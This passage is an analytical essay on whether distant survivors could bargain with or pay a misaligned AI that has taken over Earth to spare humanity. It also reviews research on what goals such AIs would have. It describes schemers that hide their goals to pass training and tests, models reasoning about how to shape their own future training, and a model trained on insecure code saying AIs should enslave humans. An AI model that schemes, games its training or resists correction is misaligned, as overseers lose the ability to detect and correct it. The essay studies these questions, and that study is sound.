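Survivors whose branch split off in the final weeks would be ideal payers. They would have the AI's code and could run it to find out what it wanted, and they would owe payment to only one AI or a handful of close variants. Soares thinks there are almost no such survivors, because anyone who has the exact code of the AI about to kill them has waited too long. He pictures people who have seen the sky darken and heard self-replicating factories coming toward them. He doubts that even 75 lucky coin tosses could save them, and if 75 were enough, the survivors' whole universe would buy only about one star for each lost branch.

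Survivors whose branch split off some years earlier would know the companies, the researchers and the training methods, but not the finished AI, and a different training run might have produced a different goal. They would have to pay for all the branches in which roughly the same people lived and lost. Soares's best guess in 2024 was that saving a doomed Earth from that point would also take more than 75 lucky coin tosses, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

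Matolcsi found this hard to believe because the world is so chaotic. A nuclear strike on Taiwan could halt chip development, or the president of El Salvador could be persuaded to legalize experiments on designer babies. He also thought the figure was inconsistent with Soares's career. If quantum events could change the odds of success by only one part in 2^75, no researcher's work could change them by more, because whether a researcher is ever born depends on quantum events. Soares would then do better to buy malaria nets. Soares answered that people in a deterministic universe would still have reason to try, as long as they didn't know how things would turn out. But he agreed that 50 years is long enough for chance to change who is born, and that 75 tosses would then very likely be enough.

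To quantify the objection, Greenblatt supposed that takeover would be one in ten billion more likely if Soares had never existed, and that a single quantum event 35 years ago decided whether he did. Then at least about one in ten billion of the branches since that event should be winning ones. For a split ten years ago, he imagined using ten coin tosses to give Soares one extra week of work, perhaps by sparing him an illness. If a career lasts 20 years, the extra week lowers the chance of takeover by about one in ten trillion. Only about one branch in a thousand gets all ten tosses right, so at least one branch in 10^16 wins, which is about four million times more than one in 2^75.

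Greenblatt called the argument messy, and it has a gap that favors Soares. The one-in-ten-billion figure is an average over worlds where the outcome is close and worlds where it is settled. It could come entirely from the close ones, in which case it would not apply to the neighbors of a doomed world. Soares accepted that his work matters only in worlds where it could change the outcome, but those are not the worlds that need rescuing.

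If the split happened a few generations ago, different people built the AI. The survivors would share our biology and our history up to the split, but would have to work out what happened in our branch afterward. Soares said he had no idea how many chance events in the 1880s it would have taken to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science. He doubted that humanity survives in anywhere near 1% of all the branches of the past 12,000 years. Survivors in this group whose branches split off more recently would still have a personal motive. Greenblatt pointed out that anyone over 50 also exists in branches that split off 35 years ago, and would probably care about the versions of themselves and their children there at least a tenth as much as about those in closer branches.

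Soares used dath ilan, a fictional world much more competent than ours, to estimate how much distant survivors could help each lost civilization. Suppose one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and survives, and the rest resemble Earth and die. The survivors could toss 30 quantum coins to pick one of the billion lost civilizations, then spend a millionth of their resources on rescuing it. Averaged over all the lost civilizations, that comes to a quadrillionth of a universe each (Soares said a quintillionth), or the matter of about 30 trillion Earths. Soares objected that dath ilan would have to pick from all the plausible civilizations instead of only the ones that really died, so it would need more than 30 tosses.

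Other evolved species know nothing about humans in particular and might have to pay for every civilization that lost to its own AI. Greenblatt supposed that evolved life keeps control of about 1% of the multiverse and would spend a millionth of that share on saving aliens. Soares was willing to assume the 1% but expected these species to spend their resources on creatures more like themselves.

The table uses Greenblatt's millionth for every group of survivors. It divides their payments evenly among the losers and assumes the survivors guess every AI's goal correctly.

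| When the survivors split from us | Share of branches that win | Basis for the share | Payment for each lost civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last weeks | below 1 in 2^75 | Soares's guess | less than one Earth |
| 10 years ago | 1 in 10^16 | Greenblatt's extra week of work | 3 million Earths |
| 35 years ago | 1 in 10^10 | Greenblatt's example of one birth | 3 trillion Earths |
| Before humans evolved | 1 in 100 | Greenblatt's assumption for all evolved life | 3 × 10^20 Earths |

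Survivors from ten years ago could easily pay an AI that gave up a single planet. Only the last group could make up for a year's delay at Matolcsi's upper figure, and it would just break even. The payment grows by a factor of 10^14 from the second row to the last, so the more distant payers do better as long as their guesses are worse by less than about 47 excess bits.

A distant species might have more measure than humans and still not use it to help people. The commenter TsviBT imagined that in the Triassic the ancestors of crocodiles had a 20% chance of eventually producing a civilization with an aligned AI, while humans with an aligned AI appear in only 0.01% of the branches from that time. Crocodile civilizations would then have 2,000 times as much measure as humane ones, and an AI looking for the richest payers might try to please the crocodiles. TsviBT granted that an AI on Earth could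 predict human wishes more easily, because it has humans to study. Matolcsi doubted that the descendants of clever crows would care much about crows that never got beyond animal intelligence. Human payers, by contrast, might include people who lived through the 2020s and remember fearing for their families.

### Insuring one another before the outcome is known

Matolcsi denied that the survivors had to be close relatives, and asked why the odds should be counted from the present and not from 200 years ago. He argued that the payers need only resemble us enough to think of a similar bargain, and he expected most civilizations to worry enough about AI beforehand to do so. He concluded that our own willingness to pay is partly responsible for saving us. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue a woman and claims some of the credit because the child would do the same if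 strong enough. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for dath ilan but not for branches that contain the same people as ours, because those people's decisions should be strongly linked to our own.

Distant civilizations could have a self-interested reason to pay if they had insured one another. In Greenblatt's example, life evolves on three planets in one universe. Each species thinks it has a 50% chance of losing to its AI, independently of the others, and would pay up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that wins will pay the AIs on the planets that lose. A species then dies only if all three lose, so each survives with probability 7/8 instead of 1/2. If the three outcomes were perfectly correlated, the agreement would achieve nothing.

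The example leaves out the problem of knowing what the AIs want. Its planets share a universe, so the winners could eventually visit the losing planets and ask the AIs there. Insurers in separate branches would have to guess the goals of AIs built by species they had never met, and a larger pool would include more of these AIs.

Soares objected that competent civilizations would drop out of the insurance pool. People don't join a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who has "a tumor the size of a grapefruit in his throat", and a competent civilization could tell, by thinking a little longer, that it was not a smoker. Greenblatt answered that everyone would have wanted to sign up at the age of ten, before anyone smoked. He compared a civilization's competence to a digit of pi that it could look up but hasn't. An updateless agent would not change its decision after learning the digit.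 Soares thought this resembled a contract that is void if you read the fine print, and that competent civilizations would be right to suspect somebody was trying to cheat them.

Greenblatt replied that the pool could work without tricking anyone, because it could consist entirely of civilizations that look as competent as ours does now, all facing perhaps an 85% chance of takeover. Even if the problem turned out very hard, he expected more than one in a thousand of them to keep control, and thought that would be easily enough to pay for the rest. Soares expected their failures to be much more closely correlated than Greenblatt did. He argued that if dath ilan can handle the problem and Earth can't, a pool of aliens who resemble us is hardly better than a pool of all the human branches of the past 12,000 years.

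Greenblatt and Soares disagreed about how hard alignment is and how much civilizations differ, and neither had evidence that could settle it. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that insurance would matter, or 20% if Soares was right about the risk. James Faville, another commenter, guessed that there was a 30% chance of surviving through some such trade if no cheaper way worked.

Faville added that the insurer would be the aligned AI a civilization might build, not the civilization itself. Such an AI could study every physical fact about a lost civilization's history up to about our own time, while deliberately ignoring the logical facts that determine whether a history like that ends well. This answers part of Soares's complaint about fine print, because an aligned AI doesn't need to ignore anything about its own reasoning. But it assumes the insurer can find out what that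 history was.

Insurance also requires payers to know whether the people they rescue would have paid if their positions were reversed. In Greenblatt's example, the other parties don't bail out a planet that would have broken the agreement. Payers who simulate a lost civilization would therefore also have to simulate a version of it that survived, to see whether it used its wealth to pay. Payers motivated by kindness could skip this check. Soares noticed that people who say they would rescue doomed aliens rarely require that the aliens would have done the same, and took that as a sign that their motive is kindness.

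Matolcsi thought simulations could provide much the same insurance even if the AI had never considered such a pool. He would make some of his simulated humans less coordinated and worse prepared than real ones. An AI that saw its makers perform badly then couldn't conclude that nobody like them had ever succeeded, because they might be a deliberately incompetent version of the payers. He also suggested simulating an Earth in a much smaller universe, so that an AI in a universe like ours would suspect that its simulators were far richer. Greenblatt didn't think this second idea would work, because payers would have to spend more to influence places with more measure.

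### Other uses for the same knowledge

Soares also argued that payers who knew enough to make the bargain would have better uses for their knowledge. Suppose a competent civilization contains a few rogues who had a small chance of staging an uprising and launching an AI prematurely. Investigators could work out almost exactly what that AI would have wanted and offer to pay it in the branches where the rogues succeeded. He expected there to be "loads and loads of options like that", which would use up the insurance budget before any of it went to strangers.

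Paying for near misses avoids the identification problem, because the payers have the rogues' code, or at least their plans, and it seems unlikely to use up the budget. Suppose that the branches where the rogues won have a thousandth of the measure of those where they failed, and that sparing people would use a hundred-millionth of the AI's universe. Offering ten times that amount would take a ten-billionth of the civilization's resources, a thousandth of the ten-millionth that Matolcsi thinks people would readily give. But the method helps only people whose neighbors mostly won. If Soares is right that our neighbors would nearly all lose with us, few or no survivors would count us among their near misses.

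His other suggestion was to "cut out the middleman". Payers who can work out which civilization died, and what its AI wanted, could bring those people back themselves and pay the AI nothing. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, similarly thought it would be much easier to rebuild Earth as a reserve in a universe with an aligned superintelligence, and was not sure he wanted to spend his bargaining power on preventing extinction elsewhere. TsviBT proposed simulating many possible worlds, using quantum coins to vary the details, and pulling people out just before anything killed them.

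Recreating the dead needs no cooperation from any AI, so it doesn't depend on whether a young AI can predict its payers or believes in simulators. But the payers then have to identify the people the AI killed instead of the AI's goal. Even one unknown yes-or-no fact about each of eight billion people adds up to eight billion bits, compared with the 100 that quetzal_rainbow allowed for an AI. The payers can draw lots among possible populations, as they can among goals, but their guesses still have to match real populations about as often as those populations occur. That is probably harder than matching goals, since many different populations could build an AI that wants paperclips, and the same paperclips would pay all of those AIs. A wrong guess about people also does less harm, because strangers created by mistake can enjoy their lives, while a planet of the wrong molecule may be worth nothing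 to anybody.

The main reply was that recreating people is different from sparing them. In the same thread, Greenblatt said that most people probably care about what happens in the real world they live in. He thought they would not think it good to run simulations of happy Earths for this purpose, but would find it quite normal to bail out aliens who would have done the same for them. If the bargain works, the AI leaves the original people alive on their own planet, so nobody has to settle whether a copy is the same person.

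Habryka thought the proposal and the simulations were too alike for this to help much. He said that someone who counts copies could win any argument, for instance by simulating enough early Earths with slow AI progress to make slow progress the usual experience. Greenblatt answered that payments to AIs would change what AIs do in the real world, while simulated Earths would not.

One anonymous commenter doubted that anyone with consistent values would want the original Earth in particular. Someone who wants at least one Earth to carry on already gets that in the winning branches. Someone who wants as many Earths as possible should build more, and has no reason to stop at one for each misaligned AI. The commenter suspected that people feel there is only one of them even when their theory implies otherwise. Matolcsi said this was probably right, but he would still give up a few planets to satisfy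 the intuition.

Soares also warned that a promise of paperclips in another branch might matter little to the AI, just as people may take little comfort in a distant copy of them waking up in a rescue simulation after a car crash. He suggested that the AI might respond by tossing quantum coins and letting people live in only a tiny fraction of its branches.

Buying stored minds from an AI that the payers meet in space requires the least guesswork, because the AI can name its price and already holds the scans. The AI has to guess what buyers will want, but it can scan everyone and decide later. Greenblatt noted that scans are easy to copy, so selling them to a buyer with strange purposes would not stop a kind buyer from getting them too. He thought that running them decently would take far less than a 10^-25 share of the universe, which is about the matter in 3,000 Earths.

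Matolcsi would offer only two planets, instead of ten, for scans that an AI kept running in a virtual world, because the original people would be dead. The buyers might also misunderstand what they were buying. Soares imagined well-meaning aliens who gave each human freedom and a budget of wishes, which many humans would not survive. Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are at least 100 million light-years away, because otherwise they would probably have reached Earth by now. Even if both sides spread at nearly the speed of light, they could not meet for about 50 million years. Buyers who preferred living people could pay more for an inhabited planet than for a file, but the AI would have to decide in its first year whether to leave Earth inhabited.

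## How varied the goals of misaligned AIs are likely to be

Survivors whose history split from ours long ago have the most to spend, but they know the least about the AIs that people like us would build. Whether they can make up for this depends on how AIs come to have goals. Even great variety in the goals is not an obstacle in itself, but the survivors have to understand what produces the goals, or at least be able to reproduce it in a simulation.

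Because nobody has seen an AI take over the world, the evidence about the goals of misaligned AIs consists of theories about how training shapes an AI's motives and experiments on AIs that people still control.

### Strange goals and unpredictable goals

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If every sufficiently clever AI arrived at the same values, the payers would have only one goal to learn. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and the payers need to know how often each kind arises. Someone who knew only the thesis would have to treat all goals as equally likely, much as quetzal_rainbow did in counting 2^100 possible AIs.

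In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that training is likely to give an AI preferences that are only loosely related to what its trainers rewarded, and too strange for anyone to foresee. They compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants enjoy sweetness so much that they make sweeteners with almost no energy.

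If this is right, it is a serious problem for developers, because they need to know what an AI wants before they release it. The payers are better placed, because they can simulate the process that produces an AI's goals many times. If most reruns of human evolution ended with people who liked artificial sweeteners, a civilization that could simulate evolution would predict diet soda without a theory to explain it. A strange goal is a problem for the payers only if it depends on something their simulations get wrong.

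Some strange results of training have ordinary causes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. A new system trained on the same data would probably make much the same mistake.

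Soares's 2022 post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* suggests that strange goals might also have something in common. In it, he imagines someone building a superintelligence without controlling its goal, and expects that the most efficient way to satisfy that goal would be "tiny molecular paperclips". If he is right, the payers could be fairly sure that most misaligned AIs wanted vast numbers of some small object, and so valued resources linearly and had no special attachment to Earth. The payers might still have no idea what the object was or what exact shape it had to be.

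### Motives that survive training

Another way to forecast an AI's goals is to work out which motives its training would strengthen. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a program scores an AI's attempts at a task and training reinforces whatever led to high scores. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum post from late 2025, treats the AI as a collection of tendencies that gain or lose influence during this training, depending on how highly the actions they cause score.

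The post's example is an AI that writes code. Its score is the number of automated tests its code passes plus a rating from another model. Three kinds of motive would all lead it to maximize this score.

| Motive | What the AI wants | What the payers would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | High scores, or the influence that they bring | How its makers scored it |
| Scheming | Almost any long-term goal, which it can pursue once it has power | The goal itself |
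| A kludge of smaller drives | To pass tests, please the rater and so on | The particular tasks and scoring rules |

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, stresses that an AI with any of these motives could behave the same way during training. The payers could therefore learn a lot about fitness-seekers from the training method, and something about kludges, but almost nothing about what a schemer wants. A schemer that wants paperclips and a schemer that wants gold obelisks will both write code that passes the tests, because each needs people to deploy it.

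It is hard to say how common each motive would be. Many long-term goals lead to scheming and far fewer motives count as fitness-seeking, so schemers seem more likely if we only count motives. But a schemer has to work out why a high score would help it, and training may favor an AI that skips this step. A schemer that only ever gets to earn high scores might also come to want them for their own sake. Kludges do worse when training keeps introducing new kinds of tasks, because the AI has no habits for them.

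Developers also test their AIs before release, and the tests could remove those with more predictable goals. In one test, developers credibly offer an AI a high score for doing something harmful. An AI that wants only high scores accepts and so reveals its goal, while a schemer has reason to refuse because it wants to be released.

Schemers probably also take over more often than other misaligned AIs, because they seek long-term power. Suppose only a tenth of misaligned AIs are schemers, but a schemer is 50 times as likely as the others to take over. Schemers would then make up about 85% of the AIs that the payers have to deal with, and the selection model narrows down schemers' goals the least.

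The post lists several influences on a schemer's goal besides scoring. The most familiar is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate human text. Current models behave a good deal like their pretrained versions even after reinforcement learning, partly because they never try many of the tricks that would raise their scores. If long-term goals come mainly from the text, payers who can recreate a civilization's writing have a good chance of recreating its AIs' goals in the right proportions.

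The comparison with people is encouraging on this point. People differ in how much they want status, children or adventure, although the same evolutionary process shaped them. Nobody could predict the character of a particular stranger in another branch, but a faithful simulation of a human society would probably contain about the right numbers of ambitious and cautious people. The payers need only this kind of accuracy.

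### What reinforcement learning and harmful training produce

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model care about its score. This is hard to measure because, when the score rewards what the developers want, a model that wants a high score behaves just like a model that wants what its developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader (the automated process that scores the model) that rewarded finishing the task, and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

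Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

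The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the documents described style preferences, though its strength varied by test. When the documents set users against developers and left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little over the run. The researchers also tested another model, gpt-oss-120b. Its average shift toward what it thought the grader wanted was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

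These results suggest that heavy reinforcement learning could give quite different AIs a similar motive. If so, the payers could predict that motive from the training method without knowing much else about a lost civilization. But a model counts as reward-seeking on the test whether it wants the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A schemer would also follow the grader as long as doing so protected its plans. The growth in reward-seeking could therefore mean that more AIs share the same simple goal, or that more AIs behave alike in training but want completely different things.

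Harmful training sometimes changes a model's whole character, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were then malicious, and it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Training on number sequences with sinister associations had a similar effect, though mainly when the questions resembled the training examples.

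These models seem to have adopted a villain's character already learned from human writing. If so, different mistakes in training could lead to the same few characters, and payers with access to similar writing could anticipate them. But such a character does not determine what an AI would do with a galaxy, and an AI that really wanted to harm people might want nothing that the payers would agree to provide.

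The effect also depends on details of the training. When Betley's team added a request for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not make the model malicious. Højmark and colleagues cite later studies in which training a model to cheat also led to misbehavior on unrelated prompts, and in which changing the training instructions partly prevented this. *The behavioral selection model* mentions an Anthropic model that cared about cheating on coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation. A sentence in the training instructions might therefore determine whether an AI becomes broadly malicious or only cheats occasionally. Payers who simulated the training without that sentence would misestimate the proportion of AIs of each kind.

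### Whether different models want the same things

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compared the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these descriptions, in both orders, and asked which state it would prefer. They then looked for a set of numerical values that would explain each model's choices.

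The larger models were more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The values of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. The researchers think this is mainly because the models learned from overlapping text.

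Agreement of this kind could save the payers a great deal. Suppose an AI's goal depends on the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and all the real AIs share the same answers. Payers who knew none of the answers would be 100 bits short. If they could predict each answer with 95% accuracy and divided their budget accordingly, they would be about 29 bits short on average, and at 99% about 8 bits short. With a ten-millionth of their universe, they could cover 29 bits if the AI had to give up only one planet, but not even 8 if it had to give up a hundred-millionth of its universe.

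Similarity among misaligned AIs' goals probably helps some payers more than others. A civilization that split from ours ten years ago has nearly all the same books and websites, so its own AIs are a fair guide to ours. A civilization of crows or crocodiles has none of those texts, so it would have to simulate a human history well enough to produce something like our literature, and any systematic error in that literature could carry over into the goals it predicts.

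Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, judged models' preferences by what they chose to do, not by what they said they preferred. They tested 20 models from ten companies. Each model chose between two questions to answer, or two professional tasks to work on, and then had to start on its choice. Nearly all the models liked explaining concepts and fixing technical problems. All 20 avoided questions that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations, and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

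To find out what the models liked best, the researchers let them write about anything they wanted, then invented questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model chose these "leisure" questions over every other kind. The rank correlation between two models' preferences for types of question was typically about 0.79, where 1 would mean that they ranked the types in the same order.

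Wang and colleagues point out that some of these preferences have no obvious connection with training. Companies have little reason to teach a model to dislike real estate, for example, but work from that sector ranked at the bottom. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that preferences will be strange. But models from different companies had similar strange preferences, which helps anyone trying to match them.

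The models agreed less about professional tasks. Correlations were around 0.5 to 0.6, and for some pairs of models they were close to zero or slightly negative. The researchers also gave each model free time with web access and a computer, and the models behaved differently from one another. Of these experiments, the free-time sessions come closest to showing payers what an AI would do with planets of its own.

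Two AIs can rank most outcomes similarly and still have very different favorites, just as two people can agree about nearly every dish on a menu and order different meals. An AI whose value is linear in resources would spend everything on whatever gave it the most satisfaction per unit of matter, so the payers would have to identify its top choice correctly. That choice may be something no researcher thought to list.

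### Whether the measured preferences are real

Some of the preferences in these experiments may come from how researchers ask the questions. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the same model by having it compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side, it valued lives unequally across countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose the neutral option every time.

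Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly, so the neutral answers could be polite denials. They could also be accurate, in which case the forced choices show only how the model breaks ties. Either way, the preference is weak evidence of what an AI would fill a universe with.

Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted a model's survey responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

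*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, which gave 3,000 series of seven comparisons for each model. A series passed if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

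| Version of GPT-5.4 | Series that passed without reasoning | Series that passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. The models failed it often, and the largest was not the most consistent. Letting a model reason before answering helped more than making it bigger.

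This contradicts the earlier findings less than it might seem to. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models on topics such as religions, animals and countries. The rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models made more consistent choices. Current models seem able to rank a fixed list quite reliably without having a settled set of values that extends beyond it.

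Models may not act on their rankings either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between what the seven models preferred and what influenced their behavior. The literature review in *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise finds that what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which models professed almost identical values but often behaved in ways that departed from them.

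This gap matters to the payers because they can bargain only with an AI that changes its behavior to get more of what it wants. A model that ranks outcomes consistently but ignores the ranking when it acts seems unlikely to take over a world, so the AIs in the losing branches have probably developed firmer goals than today's models have. The experiments give little evidence about what those goals would be.

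Wang and colleagues cite Buchanan and Foster (2026), who found that every model they tested avoided risk in economic decisions, though some did so much more than others. In people, risk aversion often means that each extra dollar matters less than the last. An AI for which each extra planet mattered less than the last would be easier to satisfy than a paperclip maximizer.

The other result is less encouraging. Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $1,000 at once and a different sum up to five years later. Its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. If an AI divided the value of anything t years away by 1 + 0.01t, and expected to make paperclips at a steady rate for ten billion years, starting a year late would lose it about 0.05% of the total value it expected. That is some 50,000 times Matolcsi's upper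 estimate for a patient AI. Choices about money in a questionnaire are weak evidence of how an AI would plan a conquest, but they give some reason to take Greenblatt's worry about impatient AIs seriously.

### Goals that an AI protects or rethinks

An AI may also influence which goals it ends up with. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman noticed that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce whatever it did, and took this into account when deciding what to do (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training.

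The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones it thought its developers wanted. The researchers warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way. Højmark and Newman guess that the model picked up this habit by reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. Mazeika and colleagues had found a related pattern, in which more capable models had a stronger dislike of descriptions of a future where their strongest preferences had reversed.

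If AIs learn to protect their goals, further training would no longer push different AIs toward the same motive, and each would keep whatever it happened to want when it first became able to resist. *The behavioral selection model* describes how an early accident can have lasting effects even without deliberate resistance. A model that gets caught cheating a few times may never try that trick again, even though a subtler version would have raised its score. To predict the resulting goals, the payers would have to reproduce such accidents in about the right proportions.

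An AI's goals could also be easier to guess if it protected them from change early. If they were still close to what its makers intended at that point, the payers could probably recognize what it wanted and might be willing to provide it.

Reflection could also change how varied AIs' goals are. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that reflection might be the main source of an advanced AI's motives, and that AIs are likely to influence one another's motives as people do through culture. Some AIs with similar initial preferences might reason their way to very different goals, while others with very different preferences might reach the same goals. Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning made a model's preferences more consistent with one another, but they did not test whether it made different models' preferences more alike.

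A young AI that expected to change its mind about its goals would have a reason to prefer planets to paperclips, because it could keep the planets until it knew what it wanted. Payers who have to make something for an absent AI would need to predict the goal it would have at the end of its reflection, or at least the goal it expected to have then.

The models in these experiments also differ more basically from the AIs that matter to the payers, because most are products that companies have trained to be helpful and harmless. Some of the agreement among them may come from that training. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that the usual training on human feedback rewards consensus and discourages variety. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to gaining power by force. If an AI takes over, this kind of training has by definition failed,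 and it might have failed in many different ways.

The payers could inspect an AI's mind and repeat its training as often as they liked, so they would not have to rely on questionnaires. Researchers have begun to develop the theory the payers would need. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups.

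Better theory may not be enough if the AIs that take over are not products of this kind of training. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that huge numbers of AI workers will design the most advanced AIs, perhaps shaping their motives in fine detail, and that those motives may be almost impossible to predict from selection. The payers would then have to simulate the designers as well.

None of these experiments trained the same system many times from one recipe to see how much its long-term goals varied by chance. The payers could easily do this with their own recipes, but to learn about the AIs in losing branches, they would have to guess which recipes the losing civilizations used and run the experiment with those.
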